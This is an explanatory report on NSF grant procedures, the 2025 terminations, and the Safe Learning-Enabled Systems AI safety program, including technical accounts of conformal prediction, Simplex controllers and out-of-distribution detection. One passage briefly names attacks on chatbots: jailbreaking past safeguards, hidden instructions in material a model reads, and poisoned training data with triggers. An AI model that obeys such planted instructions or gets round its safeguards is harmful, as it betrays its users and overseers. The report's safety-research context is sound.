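# National Science Foundation funding for safe and trustworthy AI and its disruption in 2025

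## How the National Science Foundation funds research

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US federal agency that funds basic research outside medicine, mostly at universities. Congress created it in 1950, and its budget is now about $9 billion a year, spread across nearly every field of science and engineering. In 2023 it began a grant program on AI safety with Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker. In 2025 it ended well over a thousand active grants, and the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Much of the dispute that followed was about ordinary grant procedures: what researchers have to put in a proposal, how they receive the money, and what the agency may do when its priorities change.

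### The agency and its directorates

NSF does not run its own laboratories. It funds about 3,000 universities, school systems, companies and other organizations, and provides roughly a quarter of federal support for basic research in universities, according to its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), the rulebook for applicants and grant holders. NSF is responsible for the general health of science, while other agencies fund science for a particular mission, such as health or defense. Universities rely on NSF most in the social sciences, mathematics and computer science.

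A director runs the agency alongside the National Science Board. The president appoints the board's 24 members, who set the agency's policies. The directorates report to them and work somewhat like the faculties of a university. The amounts below are NSF's spending plan for fiscal year 2024 and come from *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

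| Directorate | Fiscal 2024 plan, $ million |
|---|---|
| Geosciences | 1,577 |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 1,554 |
| STEM Education | 1,154 |
| Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) | 989 |
| Biological Sciences | 790 |
| Engineering | 741 |
| Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships | 618 |
| Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences | 290 |
| Whole agency, with construction, smaller offices and running costs | 9,060 |

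NSF has no directorate for AI. CISE, which receives about 11% of NSF's budget, is the main funder of AI research, but a robotics project can also go to the Engineering directorate, and a study of how people use chatbots to the social science directorate. NSF therefore tracks AI spending as a separate line, which came to about $636 million in the 2024 plan. The table shows the agency's structure when it made its AI safety grants. In December 2025, NSF announced a reorganization to remove layers of management and speed up decisions, according to a notice to staff from the research office at UMBC, a public university in Maryland.

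### From solicitation to close-out

A grant often starts with a solicitation, a published call in which NSF names a topic, a deadline and any special rules. A researcher, called the principal investigator, writes the proposal, but the university submits it and is the legal recipient of the money. For fiscal 2024, NSF expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals and make more than 12,900 awards, or a little over one award for every four proposals.

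Each proposal goes to a program officer, a specialist in the field. Under NSF's *Chapter III*, the part of the guide on review, the officer reads it and usually collects opinions from three to ten outside experts, who write separately, meet as a panel, or do both. They judge it on two criteria:

- **Intellectual merit**, the potential to advance knowledge.
- **Broader impacts**, the potential to benefit society and to help bring about specific, desired outcomes for it.

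A proposal has to satisfy both of the foundation's review criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. The program officer then recommends an award or a rejection to the head of the division, which may take six months. A separate office checks the finances, usually within another 30 days, and only a grants and agreements officer in that office can commit federal money. A researcher who hires a postdoc before then because of an encouraging call from the program officer does so at their own risk.

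NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) has since relaxed the formal review requirements. For awards made from December 8, 2025, it sets a minimum of two reviewers and allows NSF staff to serve as reviewers. NSF's summary of the change limits staff to one of the two reviews, but the rule itself does not include that limit.

NSF pays most awards by reimbursement. The university first pays for salaries, stipends and equipment, then draws the same amount from NSF, up to the ceiling in the award notice. The principal investigator files a progress report every year. If the work runs late, the university can extend a grant once, by up to twelve months, without extra money. At the end, the principal investigator files a final report and a short public account of the outcomes, and NSF closes the award.

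Part of the grant money pays for indirect costs, which are shared expenses such as buildings, electricity and grant accounting. A university recovers these by adding a negotiated percentage to a project's direct costs. NSF tried to cap that percentage at 15% for universities' new awards from May 5, 2025, but a federal court struck the policy down and NSF went back to the negotiated rates.

### Why technical proposals mention diversity

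A computer scientist can describe a proposal's intellectual merit without mentioning people, but must also explain its broader impacts, meaning how the work would benefit society. In the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, Congress listed seven goals that broader impacts can serve, the seventh of which is to expand the participation of women and underrepresented groups in science and engineering. In its 2024 guide, NSF also "highly encourages" people from underrepresented communities to lead and design projects.

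So a team with a new method for checking neural networks had good reason to add a paragraph about safer cars, and another about a summer course for girls at a nearby high school or about recruiting students from a historically Black college. The mathematics didn't depend on the summer course, but the course was an obvious way to meet a compulsory criterion. NSF publishes an abstract of every award to justify the spending to taxpayers, and such promises would naturally appear there.

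This makes counts of "diversity grants" hard to interpret. The White House Office of Management and Budget (2026) cited a 2024 Senate committee report according to which 27% of new NSF grants in 2024 funded diversity initiatives and other "far-left perspectives", up from 0.29% in 2021. That is about a ninety-fold rise in three years, although the participation goal had been in the law since 2010. Some of the rise may come from changes in what NSF funded, and some from changes in how people wrote proposals. The total also depends heavily on whether a technical project with one outreach paragraph counts as a diversity grant.

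On April 18, 2025, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a new statement of priorities. In the statement and related guidance, NSF (2025) kept both criteria but told researchers to put the first six goals ahead of the seventh. Outreach now had to be open to all Americans, and projects whose impact was limited to groups defined by a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, no longer fit the agency's priorities. NSF denied having a list of words to avoid, but it began returning proposals that conflicted with the new priorities, in some cases after reviewers had written their assessments.

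Because NSF applied the guidance to "all current and future" awards, a grant holder who had written what the agency encouraged in 2024 could be out of compliance a year later, even if the project had not changed.

### Three kinds of award

How much a research group loses when NSF stops paying depends partly on the type of award. For example, NSF might stop a three-year, $900,000 project after sixteen months, when the university has spent $400,000.

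Under a **standard grant**, NSF agrees at the start to provide a fixed amount for a fixed period and promises no further funding. The university can no longer draw the remaining $500,000 that NSF had committed.

Under a **continuing grant**, NSF commits money for a first period, usually a year, and states that it intends to fund the later ones. If NSF terminated a grant with three equal installments of $300,000 in month sixteen, it would have committed $600,000 by then. The university would lose the $200,000 it had not yet spent and would not receive the third installment. The laboratory would be short $500,000, but NSF had only stated an intention to provide $300,000 of that. Under *Chapter VI* of NSF's guide, which covers awards, each installment depends on satisfactory progress, an approved annual report and available funds. NSF can also reduce a continuing grant without terminating it,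 by releasing a smaller installment. It calls such reductions rare "in the absence of major unanticipated fiscal year constraints", and staff have to justify them in writing.

NSF uses a **cooperative agreement** for work in which it stays closely involved, such as a research center or a large shared facility. The agreement sets out milestones and what NSF must approve, and NSF releases further money according to those terms. A center that stops midway loses its unspent balance and all later installments, and more staff and partner institutions are likely to depend on that money than would at a single laboratory. NSF's involvement gives the recipient no extra protection, because the agency can still suspend or terminate the agreement.

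The same rule on outstanding costs applies to all three. NSF pays the allowable costs that the university incurred before the termination date, and the university has 30 days to send an itemized account. After the termination date, NSF pays only for costs that it authorized in the notice or that it considers the university could not reasonably have avoided. The cost of supporting a doctoral student on a terminated grant can therefore shift to the university immediately.

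### Suspension, termination and reinstatement

NSF's *Chapter XII*, the part of the guide on disputes, defines suspension and termination. A **suspension** temporarily withholds support while the recipient corrects a problem or NSF decides whether to end the award. A **termination** ends all or part of the award before its planned end date. When NSF believes a university has broken the award's terms, it normally writes to it first and allows 30 days for a reply. It may then suspend the award, normally for no more than 60 days, and terminate it if the problem remains. NSF can skip these steps when it believes immediate action is reasonable to protect the government's interests.

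**Reinstatement** means that a stopped award becomes active again, usually because a court has ordered it or the parties have settled. When a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate a group of awards in June 2025, NSF restored the unspent balances but kept the original end dates. Researchers who needed to make up the lost months had to request an extension, which came with no new money.

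The steps for correcting a problem don't help when NSF has no complaint about the work. NSF based most of the 2025 terminations on a different ground, from section 200.340 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the government-wide rule on ending grants. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination* (2023) let an agency end an award, "to the greatest extent authorized by law", if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". NSF copied that language into its own guide. The White House budget office revised the rule in 2024, and in the current version, eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, the priorities ground appears only as an example of what an award's terms and conditions may include. The agency must also state every termination provision in those terms "clearly and unambiguously".

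The clause could refer to the agency's priorities on the day of the award or to those of a later administration. The words "no longer" suggest a comparison made after the award, and the clause has no time limit. Agencies used it in roughly this way in 2025. But a project can also stop serving its original goals because it changes direction or fails, and a university can hardly agree to a condition that nobody has yet written. A group of states made the second argument in a federal court in Massachusetts and won on July 17, 2026. According to National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026), the judge held that other parts of the grant regulations require agencies to give notice of their goals beforehand, so they cannot end a grant solely because of priorities they adopted afterwards. The judge also saw a constitutional problem, since states must knowingly accept the conditions on federal money.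 The constitutional reasoning concerns states and may do little for a private university, but the reading of the regulations would help any recipient if it survives an appeal.

The ruling came more than a year after the terminations and restored no money. Universities also had little recourse within NSF. Its guide lets recipients request a review of a termination order within 30 days, but in 2025 NSF refused to consider such appeals when the reason was a change of priorities. It argued that it had not accused anyone of a deficiency, so there was nothing to dispute. As a result, a researcher whom NSF accused of breaking the rules had a better claim to a hearing than one whose work it found no fault with. Anyone who wanted to contest a termination had to go to court.

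The rule may change again. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget proposed rewriting the grant regulations for NSF and dozens of other agencies, with the stated aim of tightening oversight. Congress paused the rewrite until December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending law that the president signed on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's newsletter article for charities, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

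### Safe AI and trustworthy AI

NSF has funded work on both **safe AI** and **trustworthy AI**. Safe AI means AI shown, by proof or by test, not to behave in specified harmful ways. Trustworthy AI is NSF's broader label, which covers safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, security and public confidence.

A grant for safe AI might fund work to prove that a delivery drone with a machine-learned controller will always stay three meters away from people in any wind below a stated speed. The harm is specified, and the proof either holds or fails. A grant for trustworthy AI might address questions that no single theorem would settle, such as whether a hospital's software for predicting risk makes more mistakes with Black patients than with white ones, and whether doctors can tell from its explanations when to overrule it.

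NSF's April 2025 priorities put the hospital study at greater risk than the drone proposal. The hospital study has race in its research question, while race or sex could come up in the drone proposal only in the outreach paragraph. NSF said it would still support work on protected characteristics when they were "intrinsic to the research question" and the work matched its priorities. The hospital study was therefore not plainly ruled out, but its funding would depend on how an official interpreted that statement. The policy was clearer for research on combating misinformation, which can also be classed as trustworthy AI. NSF said it would not fund work that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech, and it named misinformation among the subjects of the awards it had terminated.

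## The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) was the AI safety grant program that NSF ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot, has machine-learned components. According to Federal News Network, NSF wanted to apply safety principles from bridge and airplane engineering to software. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, told the outlet that the software should be safe when released and stay safe as it adapts to new data.

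NSF had discussed similar questions at its SafeTAI workshop in September 2022. The schedule in CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* lists Pavithra Prabhakar as presenting the goals, and she later became one of the four program officers in charge of SLES. The overlap in people and subject suggests that the workshop was a forerunner of the program, but this is only a guess.

### The call and its money

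NSF published the call, number 23-562, on February 27, 2023. In NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. Each year had one deadline: May 26, 2023, and January 16, 2024. Teams could apply for a project of either size:

| | Foundation project | Synergy project |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Up to $800,000 | $800,001 to $1.5 million |
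| Duration | Up to three years | Up to four years |
| Awards per deadline | Up to 5 | Up to 4 |

Five Foundation projects and four Synergy projects at the maximum award size would cost $10 million, the program's budget for one year. That budget was a small share of NSF's AI budget. The agency expected all the awards to be standard grants.

Universities and nonprofit research organizations could apply, but companies could not. Company employees could still advise a team as consultants. An investigator could join only one proposal per deadline and hold no more than two awards over the life of the program.

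### What a proposal had to contain

Developers usually evaluate a machine-learned system on a fixed set of test examples. NSF considered this weak evidence of safety, because the system may later meet conditions the test set doesn't cover. It also accepted that proving a system safe for every possible input may be impossible. So it asked for a precise claim about safety, a list of the conditions under which the claim holds, and rigorous evidence for it.

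Each proposal needed four labeled sections, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one without reviewing it. Take the earlier example of the delivery drone that has to stay three meters away from people:

- **Components.** The team describes the machine-learned parts and explains why they suit the job. The drone might use a neural network to estimate from camera images how far away the nearest person is.
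- **Rationale.** The team states in plain English what safety means for the system and why it matters. The claim has to be end-to-end, so it covers the behavior of the drone and not just the accuracy of the network. It also has to allow for errors. If the network can misjudge a distance by half a meter, the drone has to keep 3.5 meters away by its own estimate.
- **Safety Plan.** The team lists its assumptions about the environment, such as daylight and wind below a stated speed. It then proposes a technique, at least partly automated or interactive, for establishing how far the drone has the safety property. One option is a program that calculates every position the drone could reach within the next second.
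- **Validation.** The team explains how it will check the guarantee through simulation, prototypes and work with real systems, which can be small-scale models. A Synergy project had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

A statistical version of the drone team's claim would be

Pr(D ≥ 3 m | E) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the drone's smallest distance from any person during a flight, E stands for the assumptions about the environment, and δ is the failure rate that the team accepts, say one flight in 10,000. With a mathematical proof, the team could claim that no flight within E breaks the limit. NSF accepted both kinds of evidence. In either case the claim covers only flights that satisfy E, and a drone that takes off in fog has no guarantee at all. This is why NSF also wanted better methods for monitoring systems after release and noticing conditions that the designers had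 not foreseen.

The term "end-to-end" was open to interpretation. In *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, Mallon (2023) interviewed Nikolai Matni, who led one of the winning projects at the University of Pennsylvania. He said some researchers would use the term for a guarantee on a full system instead of its separate parts. His team applied it to the whole cycle of designing a system, deploying it, and using what goes wrong to improve the next design. Both are reasonable aims, but the second doesn't by itself give users a guarantee about the robot they are using.

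The call went beyond robots and vehicles to possible applications in healthcare, criminal justice and finance. NSF counted a system that "competently" achieves an unintended objective as a failure, along with crashes and wrong predictions. It also mentioned methods for inspecting a trained model's internal logic to find behavior that external testing would miss. People who worry about advanced AI care about both unintended objectives and inspecting models' internal logic, so their work on these topics would have fit the call.

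### What NSF left out

NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. If a new network recognizes people in 98% of images instead of 97%, the drone will probably hit fewer people, but the team still won't know how it behaves in rain or how often it breaks the three-meter limit. Without the exclusion, researchers could have presented almost any machine learning project as safety research.

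The other large exclusion was research focused on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries, such as someone trying to crash a drone. Proposals could still address operator mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, because NSF included "reliability under human error" among its notions of safety.

This makes the guarantees less useful. A failure rate of one flight in 10,000 is reassuring when weather and pedestrians produce dangerous situations more or less by chance. But an attacker looks for a situation that causes a failure and creates it on purpose, so the same failure rate offers little protection.

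The exclusion is more serious for chatbots, because many of their worst failures are caused deliberately. Users write prompts to get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaking). Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model will read, or plant examples in its training data that make it misbehave when it later encounters a trigger.

SLES investigators and invited researchers discussed these problems in February 2025 at a workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) treats safety against adversaries as one of three basic types of safety. One of the workshop's four working groups dealt entirely with attacks and defenses.

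NSF gave no reason for the exclusion in its call. It did support work on attacks elsewhere. A poster list on CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, includes a project on detecting and recovering from attacks on sensors. With only about nine awards to give each year, NSF may also have wanted to keep security proposals from filling the program. The exclusion was easier to defend for drones than for chatbots, whose safety is hard to separate from their security.

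The program allowed some methods with "adversarial" in their name. Matni's team, for example, planned to use adversarial training, which in their case meant training a robot on the worst conditions it could reasonably expect. The adversary in this technique is part of the training procedure, not a human opponent.

### Who paid and who chose

In April 2023, Open Philanthropy recorded a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. NSF was to pass the money on to research projects.

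If this grant was the private funders' whole contribution, they paid a quarter of the planned $20 million and NSF paid the other $15 million. That is the most natural reading, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether the grant covered its full share, and NSF's call gave only the combined total.

Open Philanthropy's money may have gone mainly to the first round, where $5 million would have covered almost half the cost. One first-round abstract, reproduced in the grant database FindGrants, credits a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy. The abstract of a second-round award, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, has no such credit. But these are only two abstracts, and someone may have left the sentence out of the second.

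Under the terms of the call, NSF ran the peer review and made the award decisions, while the two private funders could only observe. They had access to the proposals, summaries of panel discussions and anonymized reviews. After the awards, they would also receive the projects' annual and final reports.

Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. Without this rule, an applicant could have shown reviewers that one of the program's funders already backed the project. The eligibility conditions did not, however, exclude researchers who already had a grant from Open Philanthropy.

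The private funders therefore had little say over which proposals won grants. They had a better chance to influence the program earlier, when the partners agreed on its scope, but it is not known how much they shaped the call for proposals.

### The first eleven projects

NSF chose 11 projects in the first round, two more than the maximum in the call. They cost $10.9 million in total, slightly over the planned budget, and averaged about $990,000 each.

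| Project | Universities | Main application |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild | Wisconsin–Madison | Models that meet unfamiliar data |
| Vision-Based Maximally-Symbolic Safety Supervisor | Princeton | Self-driving cars and home robots |
| Safety under Distributional Shift in Learning-Enabled Power Systems | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems |
| Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Systems that learn by trial and error |
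| Specification-guided Perception-enabled Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning | Pennsylvania | Robots that learn by trial and error |
| A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety | Harvard | Generative AI, such as ChatGPT |
| Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning across Autonomy Architectures | Illinois Urbana-Champaign, South Carolina | Autonomous systems facing unexpected changes |
| Bridging offline design and online adaptation in safe learning-enabled systems | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Robots in unknown environments |
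| CRASH | Virginia | Self-driving cars |
| Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Autonomous vehicles |
| Verifying and Enforcing Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation | UCLA, Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Generative AI |

NSF announced the total but not each project's budget. One of Pennsylvania's two projects, on offline design, is a Foundation project. Mallon places the other, on reinforcement learning, in the Synergy category.

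Mallon's article on Matni's project, dated December 12, 2023, gives the number of projects and the total, so the results were public by the end of 2023. Cooper (2024), in *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies*, reported the 11 projects as news on June 28, 2024, but that date may come from a later reposting.

Universities that work together on a project can each hold a separate award, so there can be more awards than projects. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) lists award 2331938 for Augusta and 2331937 for Nebraska. If every university in the table has its own award for each of its projects, the 11 projects account for 18 awards. A funding dispute with one university can then stop part of a project while its partner elsewhere continues, which became important in 2025 for Harvard, UCLA and Berkeley.

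Only two of the 11 projects, those led from Harvard and UCLA, are mainly about generative AI. Most of the others deal with robots, vehicles or other physical systems. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proof of software properties) or cyber-physical systems (physical equipment controlled by computers).

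The application rules probably contributed to this. Researchers in robotics and chatbots could both apply, but an end-to-end safety claim was much easier to write for a robot. A roboticist can define a collision and test for it on a small vehicle, while a chatbot researcher first has to define a harmful answer, and the same answer may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Open Philanthropy had contributed money because of the risks from advanced AI, but the program spent much of its first budget on systems with more familiar risks. Some of the methods may carry over to more general AI systems if researchers can write equally precise safety claims for them.

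### The second round

There was a second round of awards, but its size is uncertain. CPS-VO lists two of them, both running from October 1, 2024, to September 30, 2027:

- Award 2416835, which Tianyi Zhang leads at Purdue University, is for testing and repairing the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. The hub's poster list has the same award under Bo Han of George Mason University, so the two universities probably share the project.
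- Award 2415479, which Kyriakos Vamvoudakis leads at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is for combining learning methods that use an explicit model of a system with methods that don't. It is part of a collaborative project, so at least one more award probably belongs to it.

These are almost certainly not all the awards in the round. NSF had planned nine awards and $10 million for fiscal 2024. If it kept to the overall limit of $20 million, it had about $9.1 million left to spend after the first round, but the round's actual total is not known.

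The guest list of the February 2025 workshop includes dozens of researchers from universities outside the first cohort, but it does not show which of them held grants either.

### Why there was no third round

NSF planned the call for two years from the start, with two deadlines and two years of funding. Its limit on awards per investigator gave the program's duration as "FY 2023 – FY 2024". HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an entry in a database of federal funding opportunities, lists the archive date as February 15, 2024, which was 30 days after the final deadline. President Trump's second term began eleven months later, so the disruption of 2025 did not close the call.

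It is unclear whether the partners had hoped to continue. NSF's page for the *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program is marked "archived" and lists no reason or successor. There is no sign that NSF and Open Philanthropy had agreed on an extension, or that either withdrew from one. On the available evidence, the partnership ran for its planned term and was not renewed.

Some of the people involved wanted the program to continue. The organizers of the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, held in February 2025, announced that it would help "broaden the scope of SLES". The workshop brought the grant holders together with specialists in language models and machine learning theory. Participants later called the 2023 and 2024 calls the "first two iterations", which suggests that they did not consider the program finished.

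They also argued for further public funding. Companies find it difficult to make money from safety, they said, and so give it less priority, which leaves work for universities with government support. This argument was weaker for problems such as embarrassing chatbot failures, which companies have reason to fix themselves because they lose customers over them. Companies have less reason to pay for general theory that their competitors can use too, and the workshop's agenda contained a good deal of it.

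The workshop took place five weeks after the change of administration. NSF may have discussed a renewal and then dropped it because of the new priorities or the shortage of money, but no public evidence shows this. When NSF began its mass terminations in April 2025, SLES had no open call for proposals, but it had active grants, some with more than two years left to run.

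## What the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects studied

The first SLES grants were little more than a year old when the recipients met at the University of Pennsylvania on February 26, 2025. Most teams had built only parts of a safety method. One was working out how large an error margin a robot needs, another how a simple controller can take over from a learned one, and a third how to detect when a model's input is new to it. Two teams worked on language models. It is not always clear which results the program funded, because a laboratory usually holds several grants and the researchers presented related work together.

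### Error margins for a robot that learns

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. It receives rewards for good results and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase them. A robot with a high average reward can still occasionally spill boiling water. Rajeev Alur, Osbert Bastani, Dinesh Jayaraman and Eric Wong at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to train robots for kitchen jobs, such as cooking pasta, with precise limits on failures like this.

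As Mallon described the plan, the team would first create a logical language in which a person could state the order of the steps and what the robot must avoid. Pictures would link the words to what the camera sees, such as spilled water. The team would then develop ways to tell the robot how uncertain its perception is, add monitors so it could check its own work, and search for situations in which it fails. Finally, the team would test the robot in a mock kitchen.

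The word "conformal" in the project's title refers to conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to calculate a margin of error for its future predictions. The method doesn't require knowing how the model works internally or how its errors are distributed. For example, if the robot estimates from camera images how far its gripper is from a hot pan, the team could use the method to set a margin, accepting a 10% chance that an estimate is too high by more than that amount.

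1. The team puts the gripper in 99 positions that it did not use for training, measures the true distances, and records how much the robot overestimated each one.
2. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the 90th smallest, say 3 cm, as the margin.
4. In use, the robot subtracts 3 cm from every estimate before it decides how far to move.

The 90th is the right one to take because the next error makes 100 in all, and it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. In general, with n recorded errors and an allowed failure rate α, the team takes the k-th smallest error, where

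k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The next error then stays within the margin with probability of at least 1 − α.

Promising a lower failure rate takes more data. With 99 errors, the lowest failure rate the team can promise is 1%, and it has to use the largest error as its margin. For a failure rate of one flight in 10,000, like that of the delivery drone in the previous section, the method needs at least 9,999 test flights. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the team might have collected, so with one particular set the true figure might be 87% or 93%. It applies to one estimate at a time, so a robot that makes 20 estimates while cooking would make two errors larger than the margin on average. The team could instead record the largest error in each of 99 complete cooking runs, which would give a wider margin that covers the whole run.

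The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that the 100 errors were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent measurements under the same conditions satisfy this assumption. But suppose the team took its measurements in a cool kitchen, and steam on the lens now doubles every error. The 3 cm margin then covers only errors that would have been at most 1.5 cm without the steam. If 1.5 cm was the 60th smallest of the original errors, the failure rate rises from 10% to about 40%, and the robot can't detect the increase from the calculation.

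A robot's own learning can also break the assumption that past errors represent future ones. Each time its policy changes, it approaches the pan from new angles, and people nearby may react to it differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this with a form of conformal prediction that is robust to adversarial changes. Such methods generally widen the margin to cover a shift of limited size, and someone still has to specify how large a shift to expect.

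Researchers had combined conformal prediction with reinforcement learning before the grants began, for instance in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (2023). The Pennsylvania team proposed to add a link from a written task, through perception, to a bound on failures.

The result that Jayaraman (2025), in *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners*, presented at the meeting came from the first part of this plan. A teacher draws a graph in which each node is a landmark, such as "block A is in the gripper", and each edge is a step that the robot may be able to learn. Several paths can lead to the goal. If the camera has a poor view of block A, the robot can start with block B. The learning procedure repeats four steps:

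1. The robot picks an edge and asks what the landmark at its end looks like.
2. The teacher supplies example images.
3. The robot practices until it can reach states that resemble them.
4. It carries out the step, and the teacher reports whether it succeeded.

With this method, the robot stacked blocks successfully in 95% of attempts. In mazes with several possible routes, it succeeded in 80 to 100% of attempts, while no other method the team tried worked stably.

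These success rates come from tests and have no conformal bound. A 95% success rate also doesn't show how serious the failures are, since a dropped block and an injured hand would each count as one failure. Jayaraman listed safety constraints, intervention during operation, stress tests and real robots as future work. The team had a better way to tell a robot what to do, which it needed before it could prove anything about safety.

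Pennsylvania's other project, led by Nikolai Matni, dealt more directly with changing conditions. Matni told Mallon that a four-legged robot learns little about safety from walking on flat ground and a lot from slipping on a patch of oil. His team wanted a theory of which data are informative in this way. The robot would also recognize situations outside its training and weigh caution against the value of learning more. Matni said, "I'm okay with losing a few robots," an attitude more reasonable for a search-and-rescue robot under test than for a car with passengers.

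### A backup controller that takes over

The Illinois and South Carolina team leaves the learned controller unverified and restricts when it may act. Its "Data-enabled Simplex" extends the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. Engineers have used it for systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16 fighter.

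A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains, the decision module checks whether the system would stay safe if the complex controller acted for one more control interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and the backup then took over for good. If so, the complex controller keeps control; otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

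For example, a car travels at 20 meters per second toward a stationary truck. The backup controller can only brake, and engineers have proved that it slows the car by at least 5 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which comes to 40 meters. In the next tenth of a second, the learned controller could at worst accelerate at 3 m/s². The car would cover about 2 meters, reach 20.3 meters per second and need 41.2 meters to stop.

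- With the truck 45 meters away, 43 meters would remain after the interval. That is enough, and the learned controller may continue.
- With the truck 43 meters away, 41 meters would remain. That is slightly too little, so the backup brakes immediately and stops the car with about 3 meters to spare.

The car stops however badly the learned controller performs, as long as the backup and the decision module both work. The proof covers only those two parts, which are far simpler than a neural network. On ice, where the brakes can slow the car at only 2 m/s², stopping takes 100 meters, and a decision module designed for dry asphalt reacts much too late. The module also needs the truck's position, which in a self-driving car often comes from another neural network.

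*DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) addressed the second weakness by duplicating the entire chain from perception through planning to control. The high-performance chain uses all the sensors, while the high-assurance chain uses only the reliable ones and plans for the worst case. A monitor estimates how trustworthy the learned components are. The high-assurance chain takes over when the vehicle or an obstacle approaches the edge of a "safety tube", a region around the planned path that the team calculates in advance from what this chain can handle. While it is in control, the learned components keep collecting data and learning so that they can recover and take over again.

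To handle ice, the team drew on L1 adaptive control, a technique from Hovakimyan's earlier work that estimates how far the vehicle's behavior departs from the model and compensates for the difference. She and other researchers had already combined it with Simplex in *SL1-Simplex* (2020), which reports a test on a scaled-down autonomous vehicle called AutoRally. The system regulated the vehicle's speed and limited wheel slip in unforeseen conditions. This compensation also has limits, since no controller can make tires grip where there is no friction.

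Tucker, writing for the Illinois mechanical engineering department, reported that the team set aside the first year for development and planning and hoped to test electric cars and quadrotors by the third. By February 2025 the team had listed seven published or accepted papers on components such as controller tuning and three-dimensional mapping. The central paper on safety tubes was still in preparation, and the investigators presented no measurements of the complete system.

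In many Simplex systems, the backup controller's safe action is to halt, which works for a delivery robot on a sidewalk but not for an aircraft. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the design to vertical landing, one of the few safe maneuvers that a drone always needs.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Both methods depend on noticing when conditions have changed. Sharon Li and Jerry Zhu's project at Wisconsin–Madison studied this problem, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

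An image classifier usually has a fixed list of answers. In *Sharon Li*, a Future of Life Institute profile page, Li describes the "closed-world assumption" behind such models: developers train and test them on data from the same source, although a deployed model will encounter categories absent from its training data. A slide in Li and Zhu's *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (2025) showed a model trained on driving data classifying an unfamiliar object as a billboard, which would be safe to drive past, with 95% confidence. The slide linked to footage of a Tesla that almost ran into a train.

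The overconfidence comes partly from the arithmetic. A classifier gives each category a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(category i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities add up to one and depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose the categories are billboard, car and pedestrian. A clear photo of a billboard gets the scores 8, 5 and 5. A photo of a train gets 3, 0 and 0, because it doesn't look much like anything in the training data but looks slightly more like a billboard than a car or pedestrian. The model assigns "billboard" a probability of 91% in both cases.

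A detector can use information that the formula discards, commonly the logarithm of Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is about 8.1 for the billboard and 3.1 for the train. The developer calculates this number for familiar images, sets a threshold that most of them exceed, and has the car slow down or hand over control whenever an image falls below it. The method fails if the train also gets high scores, and neural networks give strange inputs high scores often enough for this to be a problem.

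Li and Zhu wanted to improve detection with "wild" data, the unlabeled material that a system encounters after release. Such data can be described as a mixture,

P(wild) = (1 − π) P(familiar) + π P(unfamiliar)

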